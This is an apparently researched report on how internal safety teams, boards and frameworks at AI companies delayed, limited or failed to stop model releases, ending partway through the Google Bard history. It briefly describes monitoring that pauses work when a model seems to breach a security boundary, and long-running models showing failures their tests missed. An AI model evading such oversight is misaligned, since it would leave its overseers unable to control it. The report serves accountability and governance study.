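# Cases in which internal safety teams delayed or changed AI model releases

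## What it takes to show that a safety team changed a release

Companies that build large AI models have internal safety teams to find and reduce the harms those models could cause, before and after release. These teams include people who work on responsible AI, ethics or preparedness, and red teams, which deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. AI companies say such teams can hold back a model that is not ready. Between 2019 and 2026, companies delayed, scaled back or abandoned a number of launches for what they, their former staff or the press said were safety reasons. In other cases, leaders reportedly skipped, rushed or overruled the safety review.

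It is hard to show that a safety team changed a release, because launches are delayed for many reasons and a company gets some credit for attributing a delay to caution.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they train the model on enormous amounts of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad but unrefined abilities. In post-training, they reward some outputs and penalise others, alternating between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. In system integration, they turn the model into a product by adding, for example, a chat interface, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests. They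 then deploy the product, and afterwards monitor and update it.

Staff can do safety work at each of these stages. They can remove dangerous knowledge from the data, test the model between rounds of post-training, build the filters, and watch for misuse once people are using the product. Developers spread safeguards across the stages so that a single failure does less damage, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) from a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

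In this report, a model is released when people outside the company can use it, through an app, a paid interface or downloadable weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets). Internal deployment, where only the company's own employees use the model, doesn't count. A good deal of safety work happens before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containing models in isolated environments during research, testing and closely monitoring them while employees use them, and adding protections against large-scale misuse for outside users. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the reward-and-penalty part of post-training. A safety team can therefore delay a model long before it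 has a launch date.

A model or feature must pass an internal release review shortly before launch. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several sources of evidence for this review: model tests, outside research, internal and external experts, experience with models already in use, and investigations of serious incidents. Companies differ in who may stop a launch at this point. A team with decision power can stop it even if the company's leaders want to go ahead, while a team with advisory power can only make recommendations.

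### What a safety concern can do to a launch

The plainest effect is a refusal, which keeps the model inside the company. A postponement moves the release date. In a limited release, the company gives access only to selected users or switches off some abilities. OpenAI did this with Astra, a model with strong hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a broad release but at first kept the most powerful cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers. Staff can also respond to a concern by changing the model itself, for instance by retraining it to decline certain requests. Such a change may not delay the release at all, and it is the easiest effect for outsiders to miss.

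The last form is withdrawal after launch. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case inside the company. OpenAI gave a few employees a model trained to work on its own for long stretches, and they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This was not the withdrawal of a release in the sense used here, because no outsider had the model yet. But the mechanism is the same, and the case shows why a company may still need to pull a model that passed its tests before launch.

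An override is when leaders release a model despite a negative finding from reviewers, and a bypass is when a release or live test goes ahead without the required review. A count of cases should include both, because listing only successful delays would make every safety team look strong.

### Four questions for every case

For each case, we need to know who raised the concern, who made the decision, what changed, and what would have happened without the concern. Press coverage tends to cover only what changed, such as a launch moving from March to April, because the meeting where someone decided to move it isn't public.

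Without the other three answers, a reader can easily mistake "the company delayed for safety" for "the safety team made the company delay". A chief executive may decide alone that a model is too risky, and the safety team may hear of it only afterwards. Lawyers or a large customer may insist on a delay that the company then describes as caution. A safety team may also press hard for a delay that the leaders wanted anyway. None of these cases shows that the safety team can stop a release.

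In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which has exceptional hacking ability, to a controlled group of industry partners. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, but it did not force this restriction. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company's statement that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. The commenter was arguing with someone who took this to mean that the policy had failed to catch a dangerous model. The commenter's milder interpretation was that the model posed specific threats that called for a limited release, but not the kind of danger the policy is meant to catch. Under either interpretation, safety staff may have urged the restriction through some other channel, or they may have had little to do with it. It is therefore much safer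 to write that "Anthropic held the model back over its hacking ability" than that "Anthropic's safety review held the model back".

The restriction was also good for business. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, described it to Fortune (2026) as both strong brand-building and a responsible safety measure. A commercial motive doesn't make the safety reason false. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that by late May the company was planning to offer models of similar ability to all customers, and that it credited better safeguards with making this possible. This explanation is at least consistent with the reason it had given for the restriction.

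### Ten days out of fifty-five

The question people most often skip is what would have happened without the safety team, and an invented example shows why it matters. A company plans to launch a model on 1 March, but its servers are not ready until 10 April and its safety tests end on 20 April. The company needs five days after both are done to prepare the launch, so the model comes out on 25 April, 55 days late. An executive tells a reporter that the company took the extra time to finish its safety tests.

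That statement is misleading, even though every part of it is true. Without the safety tests, the servers would have been the last thing holding up the release, and the company would have launched on 15 April, five days after 10 April. The delay due to safety is the time between the date the model would have come out without the safety concern and the date it actually came out. Here that is 10 days, and the other 45 days of delay would have happened anyway.

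In general, if the servers are ready on date S and the tests end on date T, the company launches five days after the later of the two. When both dates fall after the original schedule, as they do here, the delay due to safety is T − S days if the tests finish last, and zero otherwise. If the tests had ended on 9 April, the model would have come out on 15 April, 45 days late, and none of that delay would have been due to safety. If the servers had been ready in time for a 1 March launch, all 55 days of delay would have been due to safety, even though the testers would have done the same work and finished on the same day. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of how hard a safety team pushed.

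In real releases, hurdles affect one another because people know about each other's. If engineers hear that testing will run into late April, they have little reason to hurry with the servers, and the 10 April date is then partly an effect of the tests. Testers may also take a few more weeks because the servers are not ready. Outsiders rarely learn any of these dates. They see the launch and sometimes a promised date.

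### How often launches are late for other reasons

Release delays commonly have causes other than safety. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compares access in the European Union and the United Kingdom with access in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason wherever a model came later or not at all.

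Compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. This amounts to 68 instances, apparently counting the two markets separately. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that generally wasn't ready. Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases late or absent in the EU and about 15% in the UK.

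The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. The study found that the EU's AI Act was not the cause, which Figueiredo (2026) reported in the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the study could hardly have detected much of the Act's effect, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models had been in force for only the last ten months of the period. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, noted that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules as the main reason for late launches. These companies also have an interest in blaming regulators for delays, because it helps them argue for looser rules.

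One model in the data, Claude 3 Opus, was delayed in Europe only if the web app counts as the release. Europeans got the web app for the model, then the highest-ranked, 71 days after Americans did, but European developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface on the same day as developers in the US.

The study offers only indirect evidence about the power of safety teams. It measures delays from the American launch, so a model that a safety team held up everywhere for three months would count as on time. Some of the "not ready" cases could also have involved safety work. The study does show that large companies regularly launch late, or not at all, for reasons unrelated to a red team. Government rules can even lead a company to withdraw a model. GovAI also records that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Mythos and Fable, the second of which it had already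 released widely.

### What each kind of source can prove

Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, and the other side can challenge their testimony. The best example of such testimony comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified in the case. Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes Kolter as recalling "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that the committee's requests for information or data had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is good evidence that a body with a safety mandate has slowed releases at OpenAI, but it doesn't show which models were delayed,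 when, for how long or why. The committee is also made up of part-time board members, not safety staff, so the testimony doesn't establish whether an employee first raised the concern.

Some statements made in court are assumptions rather than testimony that something happened. In the same trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned an expert witness named Schizer about nonprofit governance. The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained that Schizer answered on the assumption that Molo would prove certain facts, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Schizer's opinion is therefore not evidence that Altman did so. Witnesses and parties also have their own stakes. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Molo pressed Altman about business partners having called him a liar, and that OpenAI maintained the suit was mainly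 an attempt to damage a competitor.

Internal documents are often better evidence than memory because their writers did not yet know the outcome. A dated email or test log can show who warned whom, and when. It is weaker evidence of whether the warning had any effect, since the advice and the decision may be in different documents, and the decision may never have been written down. Leaked documents may also give a partial picture, because someone chose which ones to leak.

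A company statement made at the time records what the company was willing to say publicly before anyone had attacked or praised the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, announced that Astra had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity in the company's own policy and tied stronger safeguards to that finding, so outsiders can compare the test result with the response. Statements that admit a downside are stronger evidence than statements that the company takes care. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which investors would not like to read. But a company statement can hide a fierce argument between safety staff and product managers. Axios also pointed out that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares that autumn and had to reassure governments and Wall Street at once.

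Former employees who speak under their own names stake their reputations on what they say, and they may know of arguments that nobody wrote down. But they saw only their part of the company, and some left angry. Anonymous sources in the press can describe a dispute while it is still going on, but readers cannot judge how close they were to the decision, and two of them may be repeating the same office rumour. Their account is much more credible if a second outlet finds it independently or the company confirms a detail.

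The least useful evidence is a later statement by an executive with an interest in the matter. Years afterwards, an executive may recall a delay as a sacrifice for safety because a regulator is listening or because a rival has just had an accident. Such a statement may well be accurate, but it is not sufficient without supporting evidence.

### Three grades of evidence

Each case is graded on the evidence that a safety concern changed a release. A case is "well documented" when testimony, an internal document or a detailed company statement from the time links a particular concern to a particular change, and no equally strong evidence points to another cause. It is "partly documented" when good evidence supports some of this but an essential piece is missing, for instance when the concern and the delay are both certain but only unnamed people link them. It is "asserted only" when it rests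 on someone's word, without details that anyone could check.

Kolter's two formal requests are partly documented by this standard. The speaker testified under oath and was in a position to know, but without a model or a reason, we can't connect a particular concern to a particular change. In the invented example, the executive's remark to the reporter would make the case asserted only. Adding a complaint from the testers in March would make it partly documented. It would be well documented if the launch manager had written in an email on 12 April that the servers were up and everyone was now waiting for the tests, and the delay due to safety would still be 10 days. The email would not show whether the testers could have kept the company waiting if its leaders had lost patience.

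## Who has the formal power to stop a release

Whether testers can delay a release depends first on the company's written rules, and most large AI developers now publish some. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight among the elements these policies share. Who makes the decision to halt varies by company. At OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, safety staff make recommendations and executives decide. At Anthropic, a designated officer and the chief executive decide jointly. Google DeepMind leaves the decision on its most capable models to internal councils.

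### OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI's first formal check on releases of its large models was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which it ran jointly with Microsoft, then its largest investor, from the GPT-4 period on. The board had members from both companies, and either company needed the board's approval to release an OpenAI model above a certain level of ability. On paper, this was a rare power, since OpenAI's leaders needed the consent of people who did not work for them.

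Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have published the board's charter, full membership or voting rules, so outsiders can't tell how many seats went to safety staff, or whether Microsoft's members could block a release that all of OpenAI's members wanted. Both companies stood to make money from releases. Some launches and live tests reportedly went ahead without the board's approval.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

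In December 2023 OpenAI added its own rules for the most severe risks, called the Preparedness Framework. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records that the first version limited development and release according to a model's risk level and created a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, taking safeguards into account. The company could release a model only if every grade was medium or lower, and keep developing it only if every grade was high or lower.

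The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dropped the two lower grades, leaving High and Critical. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical in 2026. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. It must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

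Before a release, staff run automated tests for these abilities and send the SAG a Capabilities Report. The SAG, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as red teaming by experts or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG reads a second report on how someone could still cause severe harm with the model and how well each safeguard works. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.

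OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, "can approve or reject" the recommendation and may accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision.

The SAG makes the final decision on a few narrower questions, such as whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. It only advises on the release itself, and leadership may decide without its participation because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, so a member who repeatedly argued against launches might not be reappointed.

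The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an advocacy group, recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the SAG. The present arrangement has some merit because one identifiable person, rather than a committee, answers for a release. But people can hold that person accountable for an override only if they can see that it happened. OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. The company doesn't include the recommendation in what it promises to publish about a major release, so a chief executive could reject one without the public knowing.

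The framework also covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that worsens a teenager's depression falls far below that threshold, and the framework gives the SAG no role in reviewing it. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version but removed it in 2025, choosing to address political manipulation through its usage policies and other measures.

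If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also adjust its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

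It is easy to have stronger safeguards than a rival that has hardly any, so the real limit is the condition about overall risk. OpenAI itself judges whether a change meets that condition, and it could change the standard while a safety team was still holding a model to the original one.

### The board committee above OpenAI's executives

The strongest formal check on OpenAI's executives is the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI set it up in 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. After a 90-day review, it became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, as OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced. None of the members The Decoder named worked for OpenAI. Senior managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI addressed their concerns.

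The committee's position became firmer in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by a nonprofit. In return, OpenAI promised to put safety decisions before financial considerations. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the nonprofit's board, not the company's, but could observe all the company's board meetings.

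Under these agreements, the committee can itself require measures to reduce a model's risks, including halting its release. It also has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract. Outsiders therefore don't know which actions count as safety and security matters. As of September 2026, the Preparedness Framework still described the older arrangement, in which the full board, not the committee, may reverse a decision.

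OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but safety staff don't hold that power. Not For Private Gain, which regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to help with oversight. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board also sat on the company's. Such a committee depends heavily on what executives tell it. Under the Preparedness Framework it can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework doesn't expressly require leadership to send it every Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommendation that leadership has rejected, so the committee may not learn of a dispute in time to halt a release.

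### Reviews before the launch date

In November 2026 OpenAI set out safety reviews that begin well before launch. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, explains that a model must pass one review before employees use it in their work and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release. The SAG may check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The SAG's check therefore seems optional, and the article describes no rule that takes the final decision away from leadership.

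OpenAI would like the documentation for training runs to meet the standard of safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. But in September it called these an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard, so a reviewer can hardly reject a model yet for lacking one.

Staff have more direct power to stop research than to stop releases. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitoring pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the same people doubted that a finished model was safe to release, however, their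 view would go to the chief executive as advice.

When staff disagree about whether to publish an incident in which a model misbehaved, the SAG makes the final decision, according to 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI has also brought in independent evaluators to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their role is to evaluate, not to approve releases.

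### Anthropic's scaling officer and the 2026 revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave a safety official more formal power than the SAG has. Under the versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026, staff tested models for dangerous abilities and wrote up the results and the safeguards they planned. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the company could go ahead. They shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Trust.

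Under a strict reading, a joint decision gives the officer something close to a veto. But Jared Kaplan, who took over the post in 2024, is part of Anthropic's management, as a co-founder and its chief science officer. The people who ran the tests had no vote, and neither the board nor the Trust had to approve each release.

The policy's commitment to stop probably mattered more than the officer's title. Anthropic had promised to pause training or hold back a model if it lacked safeguards to match the model's dangerous abilities. The February 2026 revision removed that unilateral promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others raced ahead.

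OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on similar reasoning, but it applies only after a rival has developed or released a dangerous model, and it comes with conditions. Anthropic's revision changed the general rule. Safety staff there can still object to a launch, but they have lost the clearest commitment they could cite and have to persuade the leadership on the merits.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

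Google's review grew out of its 2018 AI Principles, which combined general aims with a list of uses the company would not pursue, such as weapons. A central Responsible Innovation team assessed projects against the principles and passed the hardest cases to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives who could turn a project down. Google reportedly relaxed its launch thresholds in early 2023. Two years later it removed the list of banned uses from the principles.

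Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is the closest thing to a successor for the most capable models. Under the February 2025 version, the company tests whether a model has reached any of a set of dangerous ability levels. If it has, the company makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Safety Council are among the bodies that may decide this. The Future of Life Institute notes that the framework has since expanded to cover manipulation and misalignment.

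The councils therefore have decision power within this field, which is more than the SAG has. Their independence is harder to judge because Google doesn't appear to have published their full membership or votes, or explained whether its chief executive could overrule a refusal.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets internal rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), however, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a highly capable model. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Meta similarly promises in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) to stop developing a model whose risk it rates as critical and not to release one whose risk it rates as high. Reviewers from several disciplines assess the model, and a leadership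 team then asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the release.

| Company | Safety body | Power of that body | Final decision-maker | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advisory | Chief executive or a delegate, unless the board or its Safety and Security Committee intervenes | Agreements with two attorneys general; embedded assessors, who evaluate only |
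| Anthropic (RSP of 2024–2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Decision power, shared with the chief executive | Chief executive and officer together | Long-Term Benefit Trust, indirectly, through the board members it elects |
| Google | Google DeepMind's safety councils | Decision power, for models past set ability levels | The relevant council | Outside testers, who evaluate only |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | Advisory on highly capable models | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Outside experts, where Microsoft consults them |
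| Meta | Reviewers from several disciplines | Advisory | A leadership team | Outside experts, where Meta consults them |

### What the law backs

These frameworks began as voluntary promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of 12 companies' policies, observed that new legislation increasingly uses them to hold companies accountable from outside. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

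The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Meta declined to sign the Code, but signatories commit to proceeding with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and to assigning responsibility for those risks within the company. In an annotated model framework, METR (2025) distinguished the elements drawn from the Code from those drawn from SB 53, and noted that the Code also requires developers to meet and exceed best practice.

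The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is OpenAI's separate document for complying with both California's law and the EU Code. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, drawing on the SAG's recommendations. An American company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for complying with California's law, and an Irish subsidiary is responsible for the EU Code. OpenAI gives more detail on release decisions in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive makes the final decision.

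Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer document, but several of the stronger commitments are only in the Preparedness Framework. These include the instruction to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold, and the SAG's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and covers practices that go beyond the law.

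Anthropic has made a similar split. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. TensorFeed welcomed the trend because a company can edit a voluntary framework "the night before a launch". This is a fair point, since OpenAI must publish material changes to its legal framework within 30 days, with its reasons, and present the changes to the Safety and Security Committee. But the risk of being fined for breaking a promise also gives a company a reason to promise less, and at OpenAI the commitments that would help a safety team most are largely in the document without clear legal force.

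Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU Code gives an internal safety team a veto. A company that wrote one into the framework it publishes under SB 53 would have to honour it, but the law doesn't require companies to include one. SB 53 does protect employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a serious danger. This helps a tester take a warning further if managers have ignored it, but it doesn't delay the launch. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power that no safety team in the table has by law.

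## Google's refusal to release Meena and LaMDA, and its launch of Bard

By January 2020 Google had built a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject, but it did not open one to the general public until March 2023. For most of that time its executives refused to release the technology, and on at least one occasion they cited safety. They then launched Bard, a descendant of the same project, although staff who had reviewed it thought it wasn't ready. Google's published AI Principles did not change between the two decisions, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much a negative review influenced the company.

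### Meena

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, started the project as a sideline around 2018. The fullest account is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, available from Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Some employees worried about the risks early on, because Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into producing pro-Hitler messages.

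Google first described its chatbot, then called Meena, in January 2020. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, reported that it had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 341 gigabytes of public social media conversations. Crowd workers chatted with it and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people. The test did not measure whether replies were offensive or dangerous. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not releasing a demo to outsiders for the time being because of the challenges of safety and bias, but that it might release the model itself to researchers "in the coming months".

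The Meena team wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given its language model GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020, told the Journal that Google's leadership rejected this because Meena did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman confirmed that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and said the company had barred it from wider release for various reasons, which he did not list. Three unnamed people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times that Google had considered Meena too risky. The Times report, from April 2023, is available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

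It is well documented that Google kept Meena internal because of a safety concern. The researchers gave this reason at the time, before Google had a rival's success to explain, and Nemade's account agrees with theirs. It is much less clear who raised the concern. Nemade attributes the refusal to "leadership". Google's statement shows that reviewers examined Meena, but none of these accounts includes the reviewers' recommendation. The executives may have followed a negative review, or they may have been unwilling to release a chatbot whatever the reviewers found.

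### LaMDA

Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer design behind today's large language models, joined De Freitas on the project. They gave the chatbot more data and computing power, and the team renamed it LaMDA. According to Fox Business, the two men asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, and later to release a public demo. The Assistant team, whose product had more than 500 million monthly users, ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not allow a public demo. According to the unnamed people who described these refusals, executives said at least once that the program fell short of company standards for safety and fairness.

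During the same period, Google lost Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team and were two of its best-known critics of large language models. Both had worked on a paper about the risks of these models. Gebru left in December 2020, saying that Google had fired her, which Google denied. Mitchell left two months later, after Google accused her of breaking its code of conduct. Executives refused to release LaMDA even as the two were leaving, which suggests that the refusals did not depend on the ethics staff having much influence.

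In 2023 Blake Lemoine, an engineer who specialised in AI bias, described Google's safety work on LaMDA to Futurism. He said that in 2021 Google drew up a long list of safety concerns to decide whether the model was safe enough for products. He spent a quarter of that year testing it through conversations and activities, noting biased replies and passing them to the developers, who could then retrain it. If this account is right, reviewers were changing the model well before anyone set a launch date. Google also published some of its concerns, warning in a January 2022 paper that people might share personal thoughts with a chatbot that imitates a human, even when they know it isn't human, according to a press report carried by Canal Meio.

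The public saw little of LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer were frustrated and began preparing to leave. Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters.

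Later events at Character.AI make Google's worry about people confiding in chatbots look reasonable. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things*, recounts that in 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old sued the company, its founders and Google after her son became deeply attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. More families sued, and in early 2026 the defendants moved to settle. The lawsuits don't show that LaMDA would have done the same harm, because Character.AI was a different product with very loose moderation. Google's refusal to release its own chatbot also had a limited effect, since two of the people who built it could leave and launch another. In August 2024 Google brought both of them back in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

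Lemoine also claims that Google nearly released LaMDA in 2022. According to Fox Business, he said that Google considered releasing a version at its developer conference that May but decided against it after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google maintained that his concerns had no merit and fired him for disclosing confidential information. In the Futurism interview, he gave a different date and a somewhat different reason, saying that Google had been about to release something in the autumn of 2022 and dropped it partly because of safety concerns he had raised.

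Google gave some outsiders access to LaMDA in 2022. According to a timeline in *Google Bard*, the company demonstrated a second version of the model on 11 May and opened it to public testers in the United States on 25 August, through an experimental app called AI Test Kitchen. This limited release came three months before ChatGPT. Lemoine may have meant a broader launch when he said Google cancelled a release, but Google has not confirmed that it planned one. He has only asserted the cancellation, and his two accounts don't match.

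### Safety, reputation and advertising

Nemade, the main named source for the view that Google refused on safety grounds, has also given public relations as a reason. In October 2023 he told the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz that it was "always top of mind for leaders". In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Kantrowitz names this worry and the memory of Tay as the key issues that held the chatbot back. Shazeer similarly recalls, in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), realising that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun".

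TechYes (2022) reported that in December 2022 Pichai and Jeff Dean, then the head of research, told employees that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of "reputational risk". Three years later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". In the same talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Brin admitted that Google had underinvested in the technology and had not taken it very seriously. Some of the delay may therefore have been due to neglect, which outsiders could easily mistake for caution.

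Fear for the company's reputation and concern for users are hard to separate, because the replies that embarrass a company often also hurt people, as Tay's did. But the two motives lead to different behaviour later. A company worried mainly about harm should hold a model back for as long as it is harmful, while one worried mainly about embarrassment can relax once a rival has released an equally flawed model and the public has loved it.

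Protecting advertising revenue is a third possible motive. In December 2022, the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz noted that digital ads had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before, and that people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared for the search business as well as for Google's reputation. This could explain why Google was slow to put a chatbot into search, but it is a poor explanation for refusing to show Meena to a few researchers, which would have had little effect on ad revenue.

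Pichai himself attributes the decision not to release LaMDA to its quality. In an April 2026 interview, he said that the LaMDA he saw internally was "a lot more toxic" and that Google perhaps had a higher bar for an acceptable product, according to PPC Land. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) adds that, by his account, the model had not received enough reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pichai was speaking years later and had an obvious interest in presenting a missed opportunity as restraint. But people who had used tools built on LaMDA also described quality problems, telling the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

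The claim that Google kept LaMDA from the public because of safety concerns is partly documented. Executives certainly refused to release it, and they cited safety at least once, but only unnamed people have described that occasion. People in a position to know have since cited reputation at least as often as safety.

### The "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Google's management declared a "code red" in response. Grant and Metz reported that Google reassigned people in research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help build and release new AI products. The executives on the Advanced Technology Review Council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

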